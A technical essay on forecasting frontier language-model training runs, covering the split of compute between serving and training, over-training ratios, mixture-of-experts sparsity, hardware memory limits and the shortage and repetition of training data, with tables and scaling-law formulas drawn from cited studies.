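Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives some reason to expect q to be near 1. It starts from a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training takes three times as much compute per token as serving, so total training and inference compute were similar. The essay argues that they should be, because developers can trade one for the other. In the calculation above, a hundredfold increase in tokens served, from 1e14 to 1e16, raises q only from 0.17 to 2.4, because the best model gets smaller and trains for longer.

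Spending data are broadly consistent with this, at least for the largest companies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving, $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates a roughly even split between serving and research and development (R&D). Anthropic's spending shifted toward R&D instead. Epoch AI puts its 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving. In the first half of 2026, its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving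 customers.

| Developer | Period | Serving ÷ R&D compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 0.45 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about 1 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 0.66 |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | below 0.7 |
| MiniMax | first three quarters of 2025 | 0.27 |
| Z.ai | first half of 2025 | 0.05 |

None of these ratios is q, because R&D also includes experiments, failed runs and models that are never released. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the final run used a tenth of R&D compute, an even split between serving and R&D would give serving ten times as much compute as the final run. The formula would then give more than 10,000 tokens per parameter, which is implausible for a frontier model.

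A company's serving bill can also overstate q, because it covers many models, including old and small ones, while q should count only the use of the model in question. A flagship replaced after six months may never serve many tokens. The public figures don't separate these effects, but they make it hard to argue that serving is too small to matter.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

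Reasoning models raise q because they use more tokens per question, and the reinforcement learning that trains them raises it further. Generating attempts at a task and learning from them both use compute in proportion to N, so this compute should be counted with serving when choosing a model's size. In the middle budgets for 2027 to 2030, half of all training compute is assumed to go to later stages. If nearly all of that is reinforcement learning, q is already about 1 before the model has any users, and an equal amount of compute spent on serving would raise it to about 2.

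Dean's forecast for the leading company in 2027 leans even further toward running models. It allocates about 20% of the company's compute to training runs, 20% to outside customers, 20% to generating synthetic training data and 5% to 10% to running AI researchers. The last three uses all involve running models, and together they would take more than twice as much compute as the training runs.

Developers can also run a model many times on the same question. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same compute per question, so smaller models got more attempts, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. They fitted scaling laws to 106 checkpoints with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. At every level of training compute, the best models were far smaller than Chinchilla's rule prescribes. One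 comparison used models trained with 2.56e19 FLOP and tested them on LAMBADA, which involves predicting a passage's last word. A 37-million-parameter model, trained on roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter, solved 49.9% of the questions with 27 attempts at each. The best compute-optimal model, which had 455 million parameters and got about two attempts, solved 27.3%.

This result probably overstates how much a frontier developer would over-train. Counting any correct attempt as a success makes sense for code that has to pass tests or a proof that software can check, but a user asking for legal advice has no such check and needs the model to pick its best answer. The experiments also tested only parallel attempts, not one long chain of reasoning, and used no model above a billion parameters. Heavily over-trained models are harder to fine-tune, so fine-tuning somewhat reduced the advantage of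 over-training, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed above Chinchilla's.

All these calculations assume that a small model needs no more tokens than a large one to do the same job. On difficult problems, a larger model may find the answer in fewer attempts or with fewer tokens per attempt, which would reduce the saving from a smaller N. The same applies to reinforcement learning if a larger model learns from fewer attempts.

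### Which over-training factor to assume

For the very largest runs, r may well stay close to 1, partly because data is limited. Tenfold over-training at 1e29 FLOP would take about 1,800 trillion tokens, likely more than developers can find without repeating text many times.

Distillation can also reduce the need to over-train the largest model. A developer can train a large model (the teacher) at close to the compute-optimal ratio, then train a smaller one (the student) to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The student learns more from each token than it would from the text alone. Google trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, this way. The developer serves the student to most customers and keeps the teacher for difficult work or for making more students. The largest model therefore has few users, and the developer has little reason to make it small.

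Distillation takes extra compute because the teacher has to process the student's training text, at 2N FLOP per token for a teacher with N parameters. Training a student a third of the teacher's size also takes 2N FLOP per token (six times N/3), so running the teacher doubles the compute per token. If distillation halves the data the student needs, which is only a rough estimate, it saves text but not compute. Text may be worth more than compute by 2030. Training a teacher for just one student makes little sense, but a developer that wants the strongest possible model would train the teacher anyway.

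The case for a higher r is that developers have often served their flagship models directly, and even when they don't, reinforcement learning now adds to the compute that larger models need. The penalty for moderate over-training is also small, equal to two months of budget growth at r = 5. If serving and reinforcement learning together use about as much compute as pretraining, the best ratio at 1e28 FLOP is about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio (r = 5). Higher values of q would justify a higher r, but that conclusion relies on the part of the formula that the experiments support least, and training at that ratio may require more text than exists.

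A forecaster should therefore use r = 5 for a flagship that a company plans to serve widely and r = 1 for a run meant mainly to produce a teacher model, with a range of 1 to 10 to cover both. At 1e28 FLOP, r = 5 means 4.1 trillion parameters and 408 trillion tokens. Forecasts for 1e29 FLOP runs should use values nearer the low end of the range, since even r = 2 would take 816 trillion tokens.

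## Adjusting for sparse models

The 1e28 FLOP example has 9.1 trillion parameters because it assumes a dense model. Most very large models are now sparse, and developers usually advertise their total parameters rather than the active ones that determine training compute. A projection for a sparse model therefore needs both counts and a ratio of tokens to active parameters, which researchers have measured only in small runs.

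### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In each layer of an ordinary language model, a feed-forward network processes each token separately after the attention step. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small matrix called the router. Multiplying a token's internal representation by the router gives a score for each expert. The layer runs the token through only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

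$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i(h)\,E_i(h)$$

Here h is the token's representation, E_i(h) is the output of expert i, and g_i(h) is a weight based on that expert's score. The next token may go to entirely different experts. Routers tend to overload a few experts, so many developers slightly raise the scores of under-used ones after each training step.

An expert that doesn't receive a token does no calculation for it, so the usual six FLOP per parameter apply only to the active parameters:

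$$C \approx 6\,N_{\text{act}}\,D$$

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, compared this formula with a fuller count and found that the two nearly matched at every level of sparsity, and more closely for larger models. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) uses the same six FLOP per active parameter and adds attention separately.

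Memory is different. Any expert may be needed for the next token, so the computer has to store all of them.

Researchers measure a model's sparsity by the share of its experts or the share of its parameters that it uses on each token. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Kimi Team, describes a model that uses 8 of its 384 experts on each token, or 1 in 48. Attention and one shared expert are also always active, so the model uses 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters, or 1 in 32. The model in *Kimi K3* (2026) uses 1 in 56 experts and 1 in 27 parameters. The projections below use the share of parameters.

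### Three models with 10 trillion parameters

A headline such as "a 10-trillion-parameter model" could describe any of these runs:

| Design | Active parameters (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | 10 | 200 | 1.2e28 |
| 1 in 8 active, 60 tokens per active parameter | 1.25 | 75 | 5.6e26 |
| 1 in 32 active, 120 tokens per active parameter | 0.31 | 38 | 7.0e25 |

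The dense run takes about 170 times as much compute as the sparsest one. On the middle budget path, nobody could train the dense model until 2028 or 2029. The second run needs about as much compute as Grok 4 did in 2025, and the third needs less than twice as much as Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024.

### Why sparse models need more tokens per active parameter

The ratios of 60 and 120 reflect a pattern that the dense loss formula helps to explain. Suppose the extra experts make a sparse model perform like a dense one with M times as many active parameters. The size penalty is then smaller, so the developer gains by shifting compute from active parameters to tokens. With the constants from Besiroglu's refit, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters rises by a factor of

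$$M^{2\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx M^{0.97}$$

The sparse model also needs M times less compute than the dense model to reach the same loss. If this is sparsity's only effect, the ratio should rise by a factor of about M.

Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, trained models with budgets of 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP and left between 0% and 98% of the experts inactive. At every budget, as sparsity increased, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss. But the sparse models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss, so loss slightly overstated their ability.

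Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, give the clearest figures for how the ratio of tokens to active parameters changes with the number of experts. They trained over 280 models with 1 to 32 experts, sending each token to one expert. The largest run used about 5e20 FLOP. Their loss formula has the same form as Chinchilla's for any fixed number of experts, but its constants and exponents change with that number. The table shows the tokens per active parameter in their compute-optimal models, with the multiple of the dense ratio in brackets.

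| Training compute (FLOP) | Dense | 8 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e20 | 5.7 | 17 (3.0) | 37 (6.5) |
| 1e21 | 5.1 | 12 (2.3) | 20 (4.0) |
| 1e22 | 4.7 | 8.0 (1.7) | 11 (2.4) |

Adding experts always raises the ratio, but by less as compute grows. Between 1e20 and 1e22 FLOP, the multiple for 32 experts falls from 6.5 to 2.4. The last row is an extrapolation to about 20 times the compute of the largest run. The dense ratio is about a quarter of Chinchilla's, perhaps partly because the team used heavily filtered educational web pages.

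The Kimi Team instead measured how much compute sparsity saves. They trained models with roughly 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP, keeping eight experts active and varying the total number. A model with 1 in 48 experts active reached a loss of 1.5 with 1.69 times less compute than one with 1 in 8, and 1.15 times less than one with 1 in 32. Going from 1 in 8 to 1 in 32 therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.47. By the argument above, the best ratio should rise by about the same factor. In Ludziejewski's table, it rises by a factor of about 1.8 at 1e21 FLOP and 1.4 at 1e22, so the two sets of experiments roughly agree.

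*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) is the newest of these studies and the largest by total parameters. Sarkar, Tang and Zha trained models at Amazon with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. They confirmed Abnar's three trends and found that, for a fixed number of FLOP, the sparsest models they could assess were always the best.

### What happens when the fitted laws are extrapolated

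Abnar and colleagues extended the Chinchilla formula with two terms for sparsity. With p as the share of the model that is active, it reads:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{tot}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{F}{p^{\lambda}} + \frac{H}{p^{\delta} N_{\text{tot}}^{\gamma}}$$

The formula explained 99% of the variation in the runs used to fit it but only 68% in the held-out runs, which were the sparsest. Sarkar and colleagues used the same formula but also divided the last term by a measure of how finely the model splits its experts.

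Both formulas, and Ludziejewski's, can be solved for the best split between tokens and active parameters. The next table shows the splits using the published coefficients. It treats a model with 8 experts as 1 in 8 active and uses a medium expert size for Sarkar's law.

| Law | Active share | Tokens per active parameter at 1e21 FLOP | At 1e28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues | 1 in 8 | 49 | 0.07 |
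| Abnar and colleagues | 1 in 32 | 58 | 0.07 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1 in 8 | 12 | 0.8 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1 in 32 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 1 in 8 | 217 | 1.2 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 1 in 32 | 464 | 2.8 |

None of the figures for 1e28 FLOP is believable. Under Abnar's law, a developer would train about 150 trillion active parameters on only 11 trillion tokens. Even near the range of the experiments, at 1e21 FLOP, the laws' ratios for 1-in-8 sparsity differ by a factor of 18. Differences in text and training methods may account for some of that gap.

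The laws also disagree about how the effect of sparsity changes as compute grows. In Ludziejewski's law, the token penalty shrinks faster with more data when a model has more experts, so it is better to use more parameters at large budgets. Above roughly 5e23 to 7e23 FLOP, the effect reverses and sparse models need fewer tokens per active parameter than dense ones. In Abnar's law, the effect shrinks to nothing. In Sarkar's, it persists, and the ratio for 1 in 32 stays more than twice the ratio for 1 in 8.

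Even the sign of one exponent differs. Abnar's λ is negative, so the F term lowers the predicted loss of sparse models. Sarkar's is positive, so it adds a penalty for sparsity that doesn't shrink as models grow. Sarkar's formula predicts a lower loss for 1 in 32 than for 1 in 8 at 1e21 FLOP, but a higher one at 1e28. Sarkar and colleagues warn that their data determine only two of the eleven coefficients individually, and they claim only a trend within the tested range.

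A theoretical result gives some support for a constant multiplier. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on a sparse model's error that falls with more data at the same rate as for a dense model. Adding experts changes the bound's constants but not its exponents, contrary to Ludziejewski's fit. However, adding experts only raises the bound, because the model must learn where to send each token, so the bound can't explain why sparse models do better in practice.

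A forecaster shouldn't use any of these formulas directly at frontier scale. It is safer to start from the dense ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which much larger runs support, and multiply it by the increase seen in small experiments.

### The 1e28 example with a sparse model

At small scale, the best ratio is about three times the dense one with 1 in 8 active and about six times with 1 in 32. Multiplying 20 by these factors gives 60 and 120 tokens per active parameter. With r as the chosen ratio, the calculation is the same as for a dense model:

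$$N_{\text{act}} = \sqrt{\frac{C}{6r}}, \qquad D = r\,N_{\text{act}}$$

Total parameters are then 8 or 32 times the active ones. For 1e28 FLOP, with all counts in trillions:

| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Tokens | Total, 1 in 8 active | Total, 1 in 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.1 | 183 | 73 | 292 |
| 60 | 5.3 | 316 | 42 | 169 |
| 120 | 3.7 | 447 | 30 | 119 |

The matched cases give 42 trillion total parameters if 1 in 8 is active and 119 trillion if 1 in 32 is active. The row for 20 tokens assumes that the effect of sparsity disappears at large scale. The total parameter count is the least certain figure in the table because it depends on both the ratio of tokens to parameters and the active share. It varies by a factor of ten, while the token count varies by a factor of 2.4.

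The same two cases at other budgets, again in trillions:

| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 1 in 8: active / total / tokens | 1 in 32: active / total / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1e27 | 1.7 / 13 / 100 | 1.2 / 38 / 141 |
| 1e28 | 5.3 / 42 / 316 | 3.7 / 119 / 447 |
| 1e29 | 17 / 133 / 1,000 | 12 / 377 / 1,414 |

### Nesov's argument that sparse models run short of data sooner

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* makes this adjustment from a higher starting point, the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta reported for Llama 3. It multiplies that ratio by three and by six, the increases in one of Abnar's plots, to get 120 tokens per active parameter when 1 in 8 parameters is active and 240 when 1 in 32 is. At 240, a run of 4e27 FLOP needs 400 trillion tokens, and a run of 5e28 FLOP, which Nesov expected around 2028 or 2029, needs 1,400 trillion. For comparison, all the unfiltered text in Common Crawl, a public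 archive of web pages, came to about 240 trillion tokens before 2023.

The argument extrapolates from small runs. Abnar's largest budget was 1e21 FLOP, so the sixfold increase has to hold at 4 million times that compute for the first run and 50 million times for the second. Ludziejewski's results match Nesov's factors at 1e20 FLOP but fall well below them by 1e22. Abnar's fitted formula gives only about a twofold increase for 1 in 32 at 1e21 FLOP.

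The base of 40 is also doubtful, because the reanalysis by Czech and colleagues lowered Meta's ratio to about 16. The next table shows how many trillion tokens each run would need under weaker assumptions.

| Assumption for 1 in 32 active | Tokens per active parameter | 4e27 FLOP | 5e28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's | 240 | 400 | 1,414 |
| Base of 20, sixfold increase | 120 | 283 | 1,000 |
| Base of 20, Ludziejewski's increase at 1e22 | 48 | 179 | 632 |
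| Base of 20, no increase | 20 | 115 | 408 |

The 5e28 FLOP run in the last row would need more text than Common Crawl held even if sparsity had no effect on the ratio, so the shortage doesn't depend on Abnar's results. Sparsity affects only when the shortage arrives. If the ratio is six times higher, a run reaches the same token requirement with a sixth of the compute, which is about 1.3 years earlier if training compute quadruples every year. With Ludziejewski's 2.4-fold increase, it is about eight months earlier.

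To remedy this, Nesov suggests training on the same text several times. The post cites experiments in which about five passes were nearly as good as fresh text and up to 15 were still somewhat useful. Nesov doubts that 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times would work well for the larger run. The experiments used dense models, and later work suggests that repetition works less well for sparse ones.

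Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained dense and sparse models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed and reduced the number of unique tokens, so the models made more passes over the same data. Among the smallest models, repetition began to hurt performance at about eight passes for dense models and at four for sparse ones. The sparse models still had lower loss at 16 passes but had higher loss by 32. The damage depended on total parameters and began after fewer passes in larger models, which is a bad sign for a model with tens of trillions of parameters.

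Jha and colleagues also found a likely reason. The router's assignment of tokens to experts stabilises early in training, so each expert trains repeatedly on the same small subset of the text and memorises it. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, reduced the problem. With enough dropout, sparse models beat dense ones even at 64 passes over the data, though no method fully matched training on fresh text.

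### How hardware limits total parameters

Sparse models look best when judged on FLOP alone, but training a sparser model means sending more data between chips and running many small calculations, both of which lower utilisation. Sarkar and colleagues estimated that on a cluster of 512 Nvidia B200 chips, their sparsest design would take 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as their densest.

In a smaller worked example, with 32 chips available for five days, the best model under the scaling law alone had 1.5% of its parameters active, but the cluster couldn't finish training it in time. The best feasible design was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest design could reach on the same hardware.

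Serving the model sets a tighter limit. A chip generates text quickly only if it can read the parameters from fast memory. With many users at once, their tokens go to nearly all the experts, so the whole model has to be in the fast memory of a closely linked group of chips. The group also has to store the intermediate results of every conversation in progress, which can take as much memory as the model. If half the memory holds parameters at one byte each, current and planned systems have room for these totals:

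| System | Fast memory per linked group (terabytes) | Total parameters (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 Nvidia H100s | 0.64 | 0.3 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 14 | 7 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 20 | 10 |
| Google Ironwood, smallest pod | 50 | 25 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 150 | 75 |

These limits are flexible. A model can span several groups if it runs somewhat slower, and DeepSeek served its V3 model on 40 separate servers. Storing parameters in four bits instead of eight doubles the number that fit, and Google can link far more Ironwood chips than the smallest pod contains. But a model several times larger than its group depends on slower connections, which make it slower and more expensive to run. The same applies to generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

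The limit therefore depends on which chips a developer can get. Google planned to install gigawatts of Ironwood in 2026 for itself and Anthropic. Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra for 2027, but developers that rely on it may not have enough until late 2028 or 2029, about when the middle budget reaches 1e28 FLOP. By then, the 1-in-8 model, with 42 trillion total parameters, would fit in one Rubin Ultra group, but the 1-in-32 model, with 119 trillion, would not.

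A cap on total size favours a less sparse design. Abnar and colleagues found that, with total parameters fixed, a larger training budget generally lowers the best level of sparsity. Likewise, under Ludziejewski's law, the best number of experts for a model that has to fit on one 80-gigabyte chip falls from at least 32 at 1e21 FLOP to 8 at 1e23, and at 1e24 a dense model is best.

Suppose a developer with 1e28 FLOP for training can serve a model with at most 25 trillion total parameters. If 1 in 8 parameters is active, the model has 3.1 trillion active parameters and trains on 533 trillion tokens. If 1 in 4 is active, it has 6.3 trillion active parameters and trains on half as many tokens.

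The 1-in-8 case is the better central projection for a flagship model trained with 1e28 FLOP in 2028 or 2029. It gives 5.3 trillion active parameters, 42 trillion total parameters and 316 trillion training tokens. The Kimi models are already much sparser, but they have only 1 to 3 trillion total parameters, so memory limits them far less. The 1-in-32 case suits a developer with plenty of fast memory, or a teacher model that few people will use directly.

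## Adjusting for a shortage of training data

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 1e28 FLOP needs 183 trillion tokens and a run of 1e29 FLOP needs 577 trillion. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by 2024 held about 15 trillion, according to Epoch AI. The Chinchilla rule assumes that all this text is new to the model, so a forecaster has to check whether that much exists. If it doesn't, the developer can add images and video, repeat the text, generate more text with other models, or train a larger model on fewer tokens.

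Under the rule, C = 0.3D², so a stock of data ten times as large supports a run with a hundred times the compute. If the estimated stock is off by some factor, the compute it supports is off by the square of that factor.

### How much text there is

The standard estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2022), later updated with figures for 2024. They estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. Multiplying these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, gives a median of 510 trillion.

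A second estimate, made as a check, is based on the number of internet users. It starts with the estimated 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens that users uploaded in 2024, scales that range to the number of users in other years, and adds up the years. The total is much larger than the first estimate because it includes pages that search engines can't reach.

| Stock of text | Median (trillions of tokens) | 95% interval |
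|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting the model much. They multiplied the usable amount by 3 to 5 because developers can train on good text more than once. With 20% usable and a multiplier of 4, the indexed web comes to about 400 trillion effective tokens, enough for a compute-optimal run of about 5e28 FLOP.

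Projected demand for training data is the average of two projections. One assumes that training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and the other applies the Chinchilla rule to a forecast of compute. In the median case, demand meets supply in 2028, and the most likely range is 2026 to 2032. The middle pretraining budgets reach 5e28 FLOP about a year after the median date, in mid-2029.

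Over-training at five times the Chinchilla ratio brings the shortage forward by about 14 months, because the same text supports only a fifth as much compute and compute quadruples every year. Villalobos and colleagues put the shortage one year earlier in this case, at about 6e27 FLOP. The formula gives nearly 1e28 FLOP for 400 trillion tokens, so their figure implies a stock of about 320 trillion.

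Epoch AI revisited the question in *AI in 2030* and reached much the same answer. It estimated the stock of public text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and expected that frontier runs could use all of it before 2030. Training sets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, which would take them from 15 trillion tokens to 500 trillion in about three and a half years. This is faster than the Chinchilla rule requires, since tokens should only slightly more than double each year if compute grows 4- to 5-fold. Developers have therefore been raising the tokens-per-parameter ratio by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8 each year.

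There is more text outside the indexed web, but it is hard to get. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously breach people's privacy, and no single company owns it all. Paying people to write is not much more practical. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

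### Images, video and sound

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast starts from a similar figure for text, 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web. The stock could be as low as 100 trillion if developers use only existing collections, such as Common Crawl, or as high as 3,000 trillion if they include private data. Epoch AI assumed that filtering divides the stock by five and repetition multiplies it by five, so the 500 trillion is equivalent to 100 trillion good tokens used five times each. A forecaster who starts from 500 trillion and then assumes several passes over it counts the repeats twice.

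The internet also has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Their token count depends on how compactly a model can encode them. Epoch AI's central guess is 22 tokens per image or second of video, based on one of the most efficient encoders. That gives about 440 trillion tokens, and its range of 2 to 290 tokens gives 40 trillion to 5,800 trillion. Publicly available sound adds perhaps 50 trillion to 100 trillion.

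Epoch AI concluded that images and video would allow runs ten times larger than text alone, which is more than its central figures support. Adding 440 trillion image and video tokens to 500 trillion text tokens raises the compute only about 3.5-fold under the Chinchilla rule. A tenfold increase would require images and video each to contribute about as many tokens as text. *AI in 2030* suggested that such data might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, which is possible only if the number of tokens per image is near the top of its range. Villalobos and colleagues counted 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, but didn't think this was enough to prevent a shortage.

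Allowing for growth of the web by 2030, filtering, repetition and the uncertainty in all these numbers, Epoch AI arrived at 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens, and runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. The same forecast elsewhere gives the token range as 450 trillion to 23,000 trillion, and these are the figures that match the compute:

| Tokens (trillions) | Largest run at 20 tokens per parameter (FLOP) |
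|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0e27 |
| 400 | 4.8e28 |
| 450 | 6.1e28 |
| 500 | 7.5e28 |
| 3,000 | 2.7e30 |
| 20,000 | 1.2e32 |
| 23,000 | 1.6e32 |

The top of the range assumes a favourable value at nearly every step. Epoch AI's illustration starts with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of images and video. The total doubles by 2030, 80% of it is discarded, and the model trains on the rest ten times. The low end is a better guide for planning, since it doesn't depend on a language model learning as much from images as from text. Epoch AI says there is little research on that question.

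### What a repeated token is worth

Both estimates of effective tokens rely on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). The team trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 passes over the same text. In some experiments they fixed the amount of unique text and varied the model size and number of passes. In others they fixed the compute and varied the amount of unique text.

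Training on the same data a few times did almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion different tokens. Further passes kept helping until about the sixteenth, after which the gains shrank quickly.

They turned this into a formula by assuming that each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives the effective tokens, D′:

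$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" gives a formula for D′, the amount of fresh data that would be worth as much as the repeated data: D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)). U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (passes minus one), and R* is a constant, estimated at 15.4. When R is small, D′ is close to the total number of tokens, counting repeats. As R grows, D′ levels off at 16.4 times U. Four passes over a dataset are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. Ten passes are worth 7.8 times as much, and twenty are worth 11.9 times as much.

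Suppose a developer has 100 trillion unique tokens, about what remains of the indexed web after strict filtering. The 1e28 run needs 183 trillion, or 1.83 passes:

$$D' = 100 + 100 \times 15.4\left(1 - e^{-0.83/15.4}\right) \approx 181 \text{ trillion}$$

Repetition costs that run almost nothing. The 1e29 run needs 577 trillion, or 5.8 passes, and gets about 510 trillion effective tokens.

The effective-token count understates how much the data shortage hurts the larger run, because Muennighoff and colleagues also discount parameters. In their formula, parameters beyond the best number for the unique text lose value much faster than repeated tokens do (the decay constants are 5.3 for parameters and 15.4 for tokens). The best size for 100 trillion unique tokens is about 5 trillion parameters, so the 1e29 model's 29 trillion parameters count as 21 trillion. They concluded that, as compute grows,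 a developer short of text should increase the number of passes over the text slightly faster than the number of parameters. In one test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3e21 FLOP, the model they recommended had 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla choice and a lower loss.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" tested two other remedies. Mixing in Python code gave up to twice as many effective tokens, even when the models were tested only on natural language. Strict filtering helped with noisy text but did little for text that was already clean.

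### Where repetition starts to hurt

Real models get worse with too many passes because they begin to memorise the training text, but this formula never predicts a decline. Muennighoff's team saw this decline and left out the runs they identified as outliers before fitting the formula.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) studied how far a developer could get with unlimited compute but only a small amount of text, in this case 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, too many passes over the data raised the loss. Too many parameters also raised it, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

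Much of the problem came from the training settings, particularly weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorisation by shrinking the parameters slightly at every step. Kim's team found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, loss kept falling as the models grew, towards a limit of 3.43. Using an ensemble, which averages the predictions of many separately trained models, lowered the limit to 3.27. The team estimated that combining larger models with larger ensembles would do as well with 200 million tokens as the usual method does with 5.17 times as many. A single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

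This result is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that 100 trillion tokens could replace 517 trillion in a run of 1e29 FLOP. The largest single model in the experiment had seven parameters for every unique token and made eight passes over the data. In the same proportions, a model trained on 100 trillion unique tokens would have 700 trillion parameters and take about 3e30 FLOP. Kim and colleagues were studying what is possible with unlimited compute, but the runs projected here have limited compute.

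Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the Chinchilla formula and added a penalty for memorisation. The simplest version is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

In this formula, repeated tokens count in full towards D, but each repeat adds to the penalty, and adds more when the model is large relative to the amount of training text. A version with more constants, fitted to hundreds of small runs, also contradicted Muennighoff's advice. Under that version, the developer should make the model larger and cut the number of passes above a certain budget.

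They tested this by training what each law recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP:

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

This is a fairer test than comparing how well each formula fits old data, and the larger model performed clearly better. Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay cut the penalty by about 70%. P therefore depends on the training method as much as on the text, and a developer with better methods would have a smaller P.

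A later paper, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), points out that under their law, for small and moderate amounts of text, even the best use of extra compute makes the model worse beyond a certain budget. Adjusting the training settings properly as models grow postpones that point and may remove it.

The most careful measurements so far are in Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* Instead of relying on a fitted law, they trained models on fresh text at every size and read off how much of it would have given the same loss as the repeated text. In a second pass, a token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to one half at a critical number of passes,

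$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

which hardly depended on model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, this comes to about 5.5 passes. Muennighoff's formula doesn't put the average at one half until about 25 passes. The two agree about the first few passes and then part company. By Chai and Xiong's measure, the 1e29 run, with its 5.8 passes over 100 trillion tokens, would get about 340 trillion effective tokens instead of 510 trillion.

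They fitted this rule, and a separate formula for how much repetition raises the loss, to models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, so a forecaster has to decide how much of this to apply to models with trillions of parameters. The rule for R_c may hold at that scale, but the formula can't hold along with it. The increase it predicts depends only on the number of extra passes and the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, so if those are fixed it stays the same as models grow, while the benefit of more tokens keeps shrinking. Taken literally for the 1e29 run, the formula predicts that repetition would add about 0.08 to the loss, ten times what the extra tokens would take off it under Besiroglu's refit. Repeated tokens would then do net harm instead of being worth half as much as fresh ones. Nobody has trained the models that would show whether the rule or the formula fails first.

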